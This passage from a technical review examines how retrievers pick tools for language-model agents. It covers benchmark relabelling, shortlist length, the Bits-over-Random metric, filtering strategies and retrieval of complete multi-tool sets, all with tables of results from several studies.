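L is the list the retriever returns for request q, and C is any of the valid sets. If the gold tool is eighth and an equivalent is second, counting the equivalent as correct raises NDCG@10 from 0.32 to 0.63. The table gives averages over the three kinds of tool, again out of 100.

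| Retriever | NDCG@10, one label | NDCG@10, any valid set | Completeness at 10, one label | Completeness at 10, any valid set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 42.7 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 52.3 |
| Tool-Embed-0.6B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 49.1 | 52.0 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 52.0 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 54.2 |

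*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* reports that general-purpose retrievers typically gain 5 to 7 points of NDCG@10, with individual gains ranging from 4.6 to 8.5. Even with the extra credit, the best retriever in the table finds a complete set of tools for only 54 per cent of requests.

### How much of the gain from training was real

Tool-Embed is Qwen3-Embedding with further training on tools. With one label per request, the training appears to add 6.4 points to the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 7.2 to the 4-billion one. When any valid set of tools counts as correct, the gains shrink to 4.5 and 3.8 points, so about 30 per cent of the smaller model's reported gain and 47 per cent of the larger one's came from the labels. On code functions, the same change in scoring moves the larger model from 2.1 points ahead of its base model to 0.3 behind.

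A likely reason is that the training data also has one label per request, so equivalent tools can end up as negative examples. The retriever gets better at predicting which of several suitable tools the dataset's developers started from, which doesn't help users.

The size of the correction is less certain than its direction, because ToolEX took all its candidates from the top 20 results of Qwen3-Embedding-4B. An equivalent tool that this model ranked lower could not become a label, even if Tool-Embed would have found it. The three Qwen3 models gained between 7.5 and 8.5 points from the relabelling, while the other five general-purpose retrievers gained 4.6 to 6.3, which suggests that the choice of candidates favoured the Qwen3 family. If so, the 47 per cent figure is probably too high, because it compares Tool-Embed-4B with the model that supplied the candidates.

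Taking the best match also means that an extra gold set can raise a retriever's score but never lower it, because the original set always counts as valid. This is true even if the extra set wouldn't work. Some sets may not work, because language models judged equivalence from the documentation without running the tools, and people have checked only some of the new labels. According to the paper, the final check rejects sets where one tool needs an identifier or login token from a different platform. But the prompt in the appendix tells the model to assume that such values pass between tools and not to verify this.

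One experiment suggests that many of the equivalents work. On 568 ToolBench tasks, the researchers replaced the original tools with equivalents that ToolEX had found. In all six groups of tasks, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 6.5 points higher than with the original tools. These are averages, so some of the equivalents may still not work.

The artefact was also much smaller in a catalogue of 17,810 skills, which are longer documents that explain how to carry out a task. In this catalogue, a trained retriever with 8 billion parameters led Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 24.4 points with one label and by 21.0 points after relabelling. The researchers think longer documents give the retriever more to learn from during training.

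### Requests closer to what people write

The wording of requests can matter even more than labels. ToolBench's requests are long and describe in detail what the user wants. *ToolSense* compares them with 500 short requests, such as "Find me streaming options for Stranger Things". The comparison mainly covers generative retrievers, which represent each tool as a token or short sequence of tokens. The researchers trained several of these on ToolBench's catalogue, starting from Gemma3-4B, a small language model.

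The formula in *ToolSense* counts a request as a success if any correct tool is among the first 50, which is a lenient test. These generative retrievers scored 90 to 96 per cent on ToolBench's single-tool requests but only 27 to 44 per cent on the short requests. BM25 scored slightly higher on the short requests than on ToolBench's, at 32.4 per cent compared with 27.8. An OpenAI embedding model also improved, from 47.0 to 55.6 per cent, and went from far behind the generative retrievers to well ahead of them. With Qwen3.5-4B as the starting model, the best generative retriever reached 57.0 per cent on the short requests and narrowly beat the embedding model.

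The researchers then retrained one Gemma retriever on short requests. Its score on such requests rose from 43.8 to 87.8 per cent, while its score on ToolBench's long ones fell from 95.7 to 86.6. So the model could handle short requests but had learned the style of its original training data. The original version also did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about what the tools it retrieved do, getting 31.4 per cent right where guessing would give 25.

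A language model also wrote the short requests, and the same generator produced both the retraining data and the test. The high score after retraining may therefore reflect another learned style. Three people checked a sample of 100 requests and mostly agreed on which tools fitted, but they did not compare the requests with logs from real users, whose wording may differ again.

### What a retrieval score leaves out

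Recall, completeness and NDCG depend only on where the correct tools appear in the list. Two shortlists of ten that both rank the correct tool first get the same score, even if the other nine tools are unrelated to the request in one list and are near-copies of the correct tool that require different inputs in the other. The model might well find it harder to choose from the near-copies, but these metrics don't measure its choice. *ToolSense* tests only retrieval, and ToolRet's main scores also cover only the retrieved list.

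A retriever's score also applies only to the catalogue it was tested on. ToolBench's own retriever beat BM25 on ToolBench but not on most other datasets, and *Tool Graph Retriever* (2025) attributes its success on ToolBench to training on that benchmark's documentation format. *STUN-Bench* (2026) tested the retriever on tools outside its training data and found that it failed to match requests to the tools' descriptions. *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) therefore separates the parts of ToolRet that resemble its training data from those that do not. Scores on the parts that do not are a better guide for a developer with a private catalogue.

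Adding one tool to the catalogue can make a score misleading. Suppose the gold tool for a request ranks tenth, and a developer adds an equivalent tool that ranks above it. The gold tool drops to 11th. If only the original label counts, recall at 10 falls from 1 to 0, although the user can still get the job done. If either tool counts as correct, recall stays at 1 even though the old tool has dropped off the shortlist.

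## How many tools should the model see?

The best number of tools to show depends on how high the retriever ranks the right tool and how easily the model mistakes another tool for it. A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool, but it gives the model more wrong tools to choose from. In one test, where each request needed a single tool, showing five tools worked better than showing one. In another, where tasks needed many tools, showing all 300 or so worked better than showing 30 or 60.

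For a request with one gold tool, the chance that the model picks it is the product of the first two factors in the earlier formula, P(shown) × P(chosen, given shown). The second factor is choice accuracy. A longer list helps if it raises P(shown) by a larger ratio than it lowers choice accuracy. For example, if a longer list raises P(shown) from 0.80 to 0.88, and choice accuracy on the shorter list is 0.95, the longer list is better as long as its choice accuracy stays above about 0.86.

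A drop in choice accuracy on a longer list is not in itself a sign of inconsistency. Even a consistent model could choose an added tool over the correct one if it ranks the added tool higher. The contraction condition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only lists that get shorter.

The first factor often rises quickly and then levels off. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran 140 requests against 121 tools from five MCP servers. A suitable tool ranked first for 85.0 per cent of requests, in the top three for 97.1 per cent and in the top ten for 98.6 per cent. These figures are approximate, since the paper gives precision at k = 1 as 92.1 per cent, which by its own definitions should equal the 85.0 per cent. For GitHub's tools, the top two included a suitable tool for every request. For file-system tools, which include similar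 tools such as read_file and copy_file, even the top ten included a suitable one for only 96 per cent of requests.

### One tool, five tools or a learned number

Repantis and colleagues measured both factors in one experiment. They pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, and ranked them with BM25 for each of 120 test requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to pick exactly one tool from the resulting shortlist.

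One study compared lists of a fixed length with lists of a learned length. To set the learned length, a small program went down the ranked list one tool at a time and used the scores so far to decide whether to stop. In training, it received a reward when the list included the right tool, and the reward was larger for shorter lists.

| Shortlist | Average tools shown | Gold tool shown (%) | Chosen, given shown (%) | Chosen overall (%) |
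|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| k = 5 | 5.0 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 73.3 |
| Learned length | 2.2 | 76.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 |

Going from one tool to five raised the first factor by 30 per cent and lowered the second by 13 per cent, so the overall result improved by about 8 points. The perfect choice accuracy at k = 1 means little, because the model had only one tool to pick. The five-tool list and the learned list differ by two requests out of 120, which is too few to show which is better, but the learned list uses fewer than half as many tools.

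The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that shorter adaptive lists improve the model's ability to select the right tool, based on choice accuracies of 93.1 per cent with the learned list and 87.1 per cent with the five-tool list. But each percentage covers only the requests whose shortlist included the gold tool, and the two sets of requests differ. The five-tool list included it for 101 requests and the learned list for about 92. In the extra nine, BM25 ranked the gold tool below first place, and such requests were also harder for the model.

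Splitting the requests by BM25's ranking of the gold tool makes the comparison fairer.

| Rank of gold tool | Requests | Shortlist | Gold tool shown (%) | Chosen, given shown (%) | Chosen overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | k = 5 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| First | 78 | Learned | 100.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Second to fifth | 23 | k = 5 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| Second to fifth | 23 | Learned | 62.3 | 76.8 | 47.8 |

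When the gold tool ranked first, both lists always included it, and their results differed by one request. When it ranked second to fifth, the learned list had much higher choice accuracy but left the tool out for more than a third of the requests. Claude picked the right tool for about 11 of these 23 requests with the learned list and 14 with the five-tool list.

If the five-tool list had the same mix of the two groups as the learned list, its choice accuracy would have been 89.6 per cent. The mix therefore explains about 2.5 of the 6 points between the lists, and differences within the second group may explain more. There is still some evidence that extra tools reduce choice accuracy. On the 78 requests where the gold tool ranked first, adding four more tools made Claude miss it four times.

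Improving the retriever helped more than tuning the list length. With embeddings in place of BM25, the five-tool list included the gold tool for 97.5 per cent of requests, and choice accuracy was 84.6 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives an overall accuracy of about 82 per cent, 9 points higher than BM25 with the same number of tools.

In the paper, one learned list showed 7.4 tools on average and included the gold tool for 90.3 per cent of requests, nearly matching the 90.8 per cent for a fixed list of 50 tools. But the program that produced this list had different training settings from the program that showed 2.2 tools, so no single system achieved both 90.3 per cent coverage and 93.1 per cent choice accuracy.

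The other result is from ToolBench, which had a catalogue of 3,251 tools. The retriever ranked just 50 candidates per request, always including the gold tool, which is much easier than searching the whole catalogue. A fixed list of five included the gold tool for 64.7 per cent of requests and the learned list for 61.9 per cent. The paper stresses that the learned list included the gold tool for 16.7 per cent of "hard" requests and the fixed list for none, but it defines hard requests as those where the gold tool ranked sixth to twentieth, so a fixed list of five can't include it. The learned list gained about 13 hard requests over the fixed list but lost about 30 requests where the gold tool ranked second to fifth.

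Choice accuracy can mislead in the same way when we compare retrievers. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three retrievers on 3,616 tools from Alibaba Cloud's catalogue. Each retriever passed 15 tools to the model Qwen3.6-plus. The last column below divides the overall result by the share of requests whose list included the gold tool.

| Retriever | Gold tool shown (%) | Chosen overall (%) | Implied choice accuracy (%) |
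|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and embeddings combined | 98.2 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Embeddings only | 83.1 | 72.1 | 86.8 |
| ToolLLM's retriever | 78.6 | 70.6 | 89.8 |

The worst retriever has the highest choice accuracy, probably because it finds the gold tool mainly for easy requests, which the model also gets right. The combined retriever also finds the gold tool for harder requests, which lowers its choice accuracy but raises the number of correct choices.

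### Bits-over-Random

The learned list's reward comes from a measure that Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, call Bits-over-Random (BoR). It compares a retriever with one that picks the same number of tools at random:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist includes at least one relevant tool. P_rand is the chance that a random shortlist would include one. N is the number of tools in the catalogue, R is the number that are relevant, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each bit doubles the success rate relative to chance, so a retriever with 3 bits succeeds eight times as often as a random shortlist.

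The paper's worked case has 58 tools, of which 4 are relevant to the request. With five tools on the list, the chance of missing all four is:

(54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50) / (58 × 57 × 56 × 55 × 54) = 0.69

A random list therefore succeeds with probability 0.31. A perfect retriever always succeeds, so it scores log₂(1 / 0.31), or about 1.7 bits, which is the maximum for a list of this length. The same calculation gives the maximum for other lengths.

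| Tools shown | Chance of success at random | Highest possible BoR (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 58 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The ceiling falls to almost nothing only when the list covers about half the catalogue. The paper's rule of thumb is that a retriever can barely beat chance once k × R / N reaches 3 to 5. That rule relies on an approximation for large collections. For a catalogue of 58 tools, it puts the boundary at a list of about 44, but a random list of 30 already succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

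BoR helps identify retrievers that succeed mostly because their lists are long. On MetaTool, another benchmark, the learned list with BM25 included the right tool for 96.2 per cent of requests, but it contained 80.7 of the 100 candidates on average. A random list that long would include the right tool about 81 per cent of the time.

However, the score measures selectivity rather than usefulness. Showing all 58 tools scores zero bits even if the model picks the right one every time. Repantis and colleagues link this zero to the wrong tool selections that Anthropic reports with large tool sets, but the formula contains nothing about the model. It measures how hard it is to get a relevant tool onto the list, which is trivial when the list is the whole catalogue.

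The measure also penalizes length heavily. When one tool is relevant, a one-tool list that includes it half the time scores the same as a two-tool list that always includes it. Most users would prefer the two-tool list, since it does better as long as the model chooses correctly from it more than half the time. In the BFCL experiment, the one-tool list scored 7.9 bits and the five-tool list 6.0, but the model chose correctly more often with the five-tool list.

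The paper's comparison of document retrievers has the same problem. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.84 million web passages, BM25 had a recall of 85.7 per cent in its first 1,000 results and the neural retriever SimLM had 98.7 per cent. BM25 missed eleven times as much, but the difference in BoR is only 0.20 bits. The paper takes this as a sign of diminishing returns from better retrievers. For a user whose request fails because the retriever missed what it needed, the 13-point difference in recall matters more than the small difference in BoR.

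The paper has some direct evidence that long lists reduce accuracy. When a language model classified messages using retrieved documents, going from 10 to 100 documents lowered its accuracy from 66 to 50 per cent with BM25 and from 68 to 58 per cent with a neural retriever. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, and the lists contained documents rather than tools. These results also don't show that selectivity caused the drop, because the 100-document lists differed from the 10-document lists in length and content too.

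### When the filter does the choosing

*ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) compared six ways of deciding what to show a model at each step of a task. The tasks involve calendars, email, files and contacts in a simulated environment. Each tool has a list of the information it requires and produces. To change a meeting, for instance, an agent must first search for it to get the identifier that the update tool requires.

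Their six filters work as follows:

- **All tools** shows the whole catalogue at every step.
- **Keyword top-5** and **keyword top-10** show the tools whose names and descriptions share the most words with the task.
- **State-aware** shows every tool that could run now because its required information is available. At the start of the meeting task, this includes the calendar search and any unrelated search that could also run, but not the update tool.
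- **Full causal path** shows tools that could appear somewhere on a route from the current state to the goal, which may include the update tool before the agent has found the meeting.
- **Causal minimal** shows only tools that can run now and whose results the task needs next. At the start, that is the calendar search alone.

The full experiment had 26,460 runs, with seven models, catalogues of 25, 100 and 250 tools, and seven mixtures of wrong tools. These results are for the main mixture, which accounts for 3,780 runs.

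| Filter | Average tools shown | Tasks completed (%) | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 125.00 | 32.1 | 2.78 | 56,062 |
| Keyword top-5 | 4.80 | 22.1 | 2.56 | 3,200 |
| Keyword top-10 | 9.54 | 22.4 | 2.59 | 5,356 |
| State-aware | 25.95 | 24.0 | 3.40 | 13,522 |
| Full causal path | 26.24 | 24.0 | 3.40 | 13,697 |
| Causal minimal | 0.99 | 85.7 | 0.53 | 1,125 |

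The causal minimal filter performs best by a wide margin, completing between 84 and 91 per cent of tasks with the other six mixtures. But it shows the model only 0.99 tools on average, so the filter does nearly all the choosing, using preconditions and effects that the researchers wrote by hand. This is strong evidence that an agent does well when something else works out its next step, but it is no evidence that models choose better from short lists.

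Most real catalogues have no such records. Babu and Iyer acknowledge this and suggest that a model could infer preconditions from documentation and past runs, but this experiment did not test that. Another advantage of the filter is that it seldom shows tools that send, share or delete things before the task calls for them.

Even with about one tool on the list, results varied a lot by model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed every task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.2 per cent. The remaining failures probably come from how a model follows the instructions, formats its calls or handles some other step besides choosing a tool, since there was so little to choose between.

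A short list of tools can be worse than a long one. The keyword filters cut the list from 125 tools to 5 or 10, yet the agents completed fewer tasks. A keyword filter compares tools with the original task, which does not change as the agent works, so a tool that the agent needs halfway through may never appear on the list.

The state-aware result is harder to explain. The next correct tool can always run, so the filter never hides it, and the list is a fifth as long as the full catalogue. Task completion still fell from 32.1 to 24.0 per cent, and wrong calls went up. A model that met the contraction condition at every step should not do worse when wrong tools are removed. This may be a menu effect, but task completion is an indirect way to detect one, because one early mistake can change every later step.

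### Why choice accuracy falls

*HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models on lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools, with 500 requests for each length. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right tool for 98.4 per cent of requests with 10 tools and about 88 per cent with 100. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for the other two models. The decline is clear, though all three are older, cheaper models.

Models can fail to call the right tool in a crowded prompt even when they attend to it. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) tested whether models overlook the right tool by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. In failed BFCL calls, the models gave the correct tool the most attention 80 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent by chance. Reordering the tools or repeating the correct one in the prompt fixed at most 23 per cent of failures, while changing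 the model's internal calculations fixed between 59 and 91 per cent.

In most of these failures, then, the model had located the right tool but still called another. But a chance level of 21 per cent implies only about five tools per prompt, and the models were fairly small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models with hundreds of tools may fail for different reasons.

Larger catalogues seem to affect the choice of tool more than its use. *JTPRO* (2026) compared catalogues of 500 and 1,000 tools and found that the drop in performance came mainly from choosing the wrong tool. When models chose correctly, they still filled in the inputs well.

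Training can reverse the effect of adding tools. *TimeART* (2026) varied the number of time-series analysis tools from 5 to 21. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B, a small model without special training, fell from 43.5 to 40.3 per cent, while that of a model trained to use these tools rose from 48.5 to 57.1 per cent. The added tools were useful, however, so the trained model gained new abilities along with a longer list. The result is weaker evidence about lists that grow only by adding wrong tools.

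Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, ran a related experiment with businesses in place of tools. In a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, agents searched for restaurants, contacted some of the ones they found and accepted an offer. The researchers measured consumer welfare, the value of the orders that met customers' needs minus the prices paid.

Giving agents 100 search results instead of 3 reduced welfare by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

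Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor offer because it arrives early. They also warn that the effect may depend on the design of their market. A tool-using agent reads its options in one prompt and does not have to wait for offers, so these percentages do not apply to tools. The experiment still shows that extra options can harm some models' performance much more than others'.

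### Showing the model everything

Early results made filtering look essential. RAG-MCP, a 2025 retrieval method by Tiantian Gan and Qiyao Sun, is still a common example. tianpan.co's *The Over-Tooled Agent Problem* (2026) reports that the model picked the right tool 13.62 per cent of the time when it was shown a large set of tools, and 43 per cent of the time when a retriever showed it only the most relevant ones.

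Newer models do much better when shown every tool, though filtering can still help. In the Alibaba Cloud study, Li and colleagues also gave Qwen3.6-plus complete catalogues from ToolBench. It picked the right tool for 92.4 per cent of requests when the catalogue had 15 tools and 78.2 per cent when it had 640. At 640 tools, every retrieval method did better than showing the model the whole catalogue.

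The definitions of 752 tools from the company's own catalogue did not fit in the prompt. Even with 372 tools, each selection took 55.7 seconds and about 506,000 tokens on average. With a shortlist of 15, it took 6.2 seconds and 21,000 tokens, and with 60, 14.4 seconds and 80,000 tokens. The researchers were testing a retrieval system they had built, but these savings come mostly from the shorter prompt.

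*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on accuracy. Its benchmark has 47 tasks and 315 tools, with simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights and other uses. The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Tools shown | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3 | 41.8 |
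| Top 30 | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| Top 60 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| Model searches for tools as it works | 36.9 | 25.5 |

Filtering failed here because the retriever left out tools that the agent needed. Sending a message, for example, may require the agent to look up the recipient's identifier and remove a block on the contact first. The user's request mentions neither step, so a retriever that compares it with tool descriptions is unlikely to include the tools for them. The retriever also used a small general-purpose embedding model, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

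The second factor hardly fell for the better models as the researchers added irrelevant tools, from none up to the full set. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, largely kept their performance, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got clearly worse with more than 300 tools. When extra tools barely reduce a model's accuracy, filtering them out can help only a little, but it can still hurt a lot by leaving out a tool the model needs.

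The two studies' tool definitions also differ in length. ComplexMCP's full set takes up about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 100 per tool. In Alibaba Cloud's catalogue, 120 networking tools take up more than 166,000 tokens for some models, or nearly 1,400 per tool. Showing 300 tools of that length would take over 400,000 tokens. Showing the model every tool is therefore practical for a few hundred tools with short definitions, but not for the same number with long ones.

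This makes it hard to justify a fixed limit on the number of tools, such as Anthropic's threshold of 30 to 50 or the maximum of 128 that OpenAI's interface accepts (reported in Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference*). Gemini 3 Flash lost little accuracy at more than twice OpenAI's limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a few extra mistakes in the BFCL test with only five tools, some of which were near-copies of each other.

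A developer can also put a short description of every tool in the prompt and let the agent fetch the full definitions when it needs them. *TaReD* (2026) tested this with 457 tools. The agent completed 52.0 per cent of tasks, only slightly more than with a subset chosen in advance. It did better with a subset that it could expand during the task.

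## What happens when a task needs several tools?

When a task needs several tools, the shortlist has to include all of them, and retrievers that score tools one at a time usually leave some out. Zhang tested this on AppWorld, the simulated environment of everyday apps. Retrievers that had no training on AppWorld's tools and made at most one call to a language model found every needed tool for fewer than 10 per cent of requests, even when the shortlist had room for 16 tools. The methods that do better need extra resources, such as labelled requests, records of past runs or dozens of model calls per request.

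### Why scoring tools one at a time fails

In most of the examples so far, the model needed one tool and the others could only distract it. Tools can also be complements, which means that one is worth more when another is available. Yan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *The Menu Is an Execution Prior*, give the example of a request to email a customer the receipt for an order. The request supplies only the order number, and the agent needs four tools:

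1. LookupOrder finds the order.
2. CreateReceipt produces the receipt.
3. GetCustomerEmail finds the customer's address.
4. SendEmailReceipt sends the receipt to that address.

A retriever that compares descriptions with the request will rank SendEmailReceipt first, but that tool can't run without a receipt and an address. GetCustomerEmail is just as necessary, although the user didn't ask for an address.

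Fixed scores for individual tools can't represent how the tools depend on each other. Suppose the four tools together are worth 1 and any smaller set is worth 0, because the receipt is never sent. If a shortlist's value were the sum of its tools' scores, removing any one of the four would have to lower the total by 1. Each tool would then score 1, and the four together would be worth 4 rather than 1.

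Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LIBRA*, measured how far down the list such prerequisites can fall when an embedding retriever ranks the tools.

| Benchmark | Tool that fits the request | Its rank | Prerequisite | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | update_alarm | 1 | login | 28 |
| BFCL | tail (show the end of a file) | 3 | touch (create the file) | 16 |
| SciToolEval | GetNPR2 (describe a molecule's shape) | 1 | SELFIEStoSMILES (convert the molecule's format) | 169 |

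The researchers hand-picked these cases, which their own method later fixed, but dependencies of this kind are common. According to *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, 504 of the 1,181 tools in one vendor's toolkits need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

Near-copies can also crowd needed tools off the shortlist. *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to find flights to Tokyo, book a hotel, check the weather and convert dollars into yen. The retriever scores Flight at 0.92, CheapFlight at 0.89, FlightTracker at 0.87, Hotel at 0.80, Weather at 0.55 and Currency at 0.32. A shortlist of the top four therefore has three flight tools and none for weather or currency. CheapFlight adds almost nothing once Flight is on the list, but its score stays at 0.89.

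Small gaps in recall compound when a request needs several tools. If each needed tool had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the shortlist, independently of the others, the shortlist for a request that needs six tools would be complete 53 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, it would be complete 12 per cent of the time.

ToolRet shows this decline even though Zhang ranked the tools for each request only against others from the same source dataset. For bge-base, a general-purpose embedding model, completeness at 10 was 67.2 per cent on requests with one gold tool, 42.6 per cent with two, 16.9 per cent with three and 12.9 per cent with four or more. The overall figure of 50.7 per cent is higher than any of the multi-tool results because more than half of the requests have a single gold tool.

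### Six ways to look for a set

Zhang then compared six families of retriever on two sets of tasks. AppWorld provided 345 requests over 456 tools, with expert labels for which tools supply which inputs. The median request needs six tools. MCP-Bench provided 103 tasks over 257 tools from real MCP servers, and 97 of the tasks need several tools. Zhang took the required tools from the plans supplied with the MCP-Bench tasks, so other combinations of tools might also work.

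The six families work as follows:

- Flat retrieval scores each tool against the request, by shared words or by meaning.
- Decomposition has a language model split the request into smaller ones. It searches for each separately and merges the results by taking one tool from each list in turn.
- Server-then-tool matching, here MCP-Zero, has a language model describe the server and the operation for each tool it expects to need. The system finds matching servers first, then up to three tools for each description.
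- Dependency-graph retrieval, here Graph-of-Skills, links tools whose outputs can serve as other tools' inputs. Tools that match the request pass some of their score along these links.
- Hierarchical search, here AnyTool, has a language model work its way down through categories of tools.
- Set-level retrieval learns from labelled requests which tools belong together. Zhang tested COLT and a simplified version of HYSET.

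*AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) describes a system in which a top-level agent picks categories of tools and starts an agent for each one. Those agents pick groups of tools and start further agents, which add candidates to a shared pool. The search stops once a check finds that the pool can solve the request. The full system also searches again when the agent fails at the task, but Zhang ran only the first search.

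COLT (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) first trains an encoder to match requests with tools. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes COLT's second stage, which builds three graphs linking requests to tools, requests to scenes (task scenarios), and scenes to tools. Training on these graphs adjusts each tool's vector to reflect which tools work together. Hong and colleagues point out that COLT still ranks tools one at a time when a request arrives. After this training, though, a login tool can rank high for a request about an alarm, because similar requests in training needed it.

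This table gives completeness and recall for a shortlist of 16, in per cent, and the median number of model calls per request.

| Retriever | AppWorld completeness | AppWorld recall | MCP-Bench completeness | MCP-Bench recall | Model calls (AppWorld / MCP-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 39.5 | 0 / 0 |
| bge-base | 2.0 | 19.0 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 0 / 0 |
| e5-base | 6.4 | 33.6 | 33.0 | 71.7 | 0 / 0 |
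| Decomposition | 3.5 | 41.7 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 1 / 1 |
| MCP-Zero | 0.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 63.8 | 1 / 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills | 9.6 | 36.6 | 24.3 | 53.6 | 0 / 0 |
| AnyTool | 30.1 | 75.7 | 39.8 | 78.3 | 31 / 38 |
| COLT | 32.8 | 70.2 | 58.3 | 88.7 | 0 / 0 |
| HYSET (simplified) | 0.0 | 21.3 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 0 / 0 |

COLT and AnyTool are effectively tied on AppWorld, and COLT is clearly ahead on MCP-Bench. COLT had to be trained on 75 to 90 labelled requests from the same catalogue, while AnyTool needed no training but took about 300 seconds and 90,000 to 100,000 tokens per request. Even these two found a complete set of tools for only about a third of AppWorld requests.

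COLT and AnyTool also fail in different ways. On AppWorld, 58 per cent of the tools that COLT missed ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer list or a reranker might recover many of them. AnyTool usually found the tool the request describes but stopped before collecting the tools that supply its inputs. This was the main cause of 162 of its 241 incomplete lists. Its stopping check may pass too easily when the obvious tool is already in the pool.

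The receipt example fits the flat retrievers less well. Of bge-base's 338 incomplete lists, only 54 were incomplete mainly because a prerequisite was missing. The other 284 lacked at least one tool that carries out a final step of the task. These requests would be hard for a simple retriever even without hidden steps. The embedding models were also small, and stronger ones might do better. HYSET's poor result is weak evidence about the full method, because Zhang left out part of its training and had far fewer labelled requests than its designers used.

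### Does completeness cause success?

The agent check described in the first section used COLT's shortlists of 16 tools, which were incomplete for 39 tasks. When Zhang reran those tasks with exactly the gold tools, successes rose from 2 to 26.

But the rerun both added the missing tools and removed the irrelevant ones. The irrelevant tools probably mattered less than the missing ones. On the 21 tasks with complete lists, the agent solved all 21 with COLT's list and 20 with the gold tools alone, so the extra tools did no visible harm there. They could still have done harm on the other 39 tasks, which may be harder. A run with COLT's list plus the missing tools would have separated the two effects.

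The agent in this check could not get any more tools. With COLT's lists, it tried to use a hidden tool and got an error in 30 of 60 runs, compared with 8 runs with the gold tools. An agent that could search again might recover from some of these errors. The two successes with incomplete lists show that a labelled tool is not always necessary.

### Planning before searching

A retriever could find more of the needed tools if it searched for each step of the task instead of the whole request. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, tested this on 46,984 ToolBench APIs. The retrieve-first version searches with the user's request. In the plan-first version, Gemini 2.5 Flash first invents names for tools the task might need, an average of between two and three per request, without seeing the catalogue. The system then searches for real tools that resemble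 them.

The study groups requests by how many ToolBench tools they need. A ToolBench tool is a provider's bundle of APIs, so even the single-tool requests need 5.2 APIs on average. The table gives recall as a percentage.

| Requests | Shortlist length | Retrieve first | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bundle | 5 | 37.2 | 27.9 |
| One bundle | 20 | 52.4 | 44.4 |
| Several bundles, same category | 5 | 14.3 | 18.4 |
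| Several bundles, same category | 20 | 22.9 | 29.5 |
| Several categories | 5 | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| Several categories | 20 | 28.8 | 29.9 |

Retrieving first works better for requests that one bundle can serve, and planning first works better for requests that need several bundles from one category. Both results held in catalogues of 1,000 to 47,000 APIs and with a second model, gpt-oss-120b. For requests that span several categories, the difference was too small to be reliable, and with gpt-oss-120b it was slightly reversed.

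The examples suggest why. One user wants the latest news about crime in Germany, and the catalogue has an API called "German Police and Crime News Live". The request itself matches that name, but the model's invented news_article_search_api is too general to find it. Another user is planning a London trip and needs a hotel search, a currency converter and a check on an internet address. A single search for all three finds none of the right APIs, while three separate searches find half of them.

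Part of plan-first's advantage comes from searching more widely. When retrieve-first returned ten APIs instead of five, its recall on requests for several bundles in one category rose to 18.6 per cent, the same as plan-first with five. Planning produces a shorter list with the same recall, which helps if extra tools distract the model. But it uses 75 to 104 per cent more tokens and adds a model call before the search can start. Zhang and colleagues suggest planning only when the request has no close match in the catalogue, but they did not test this rule.

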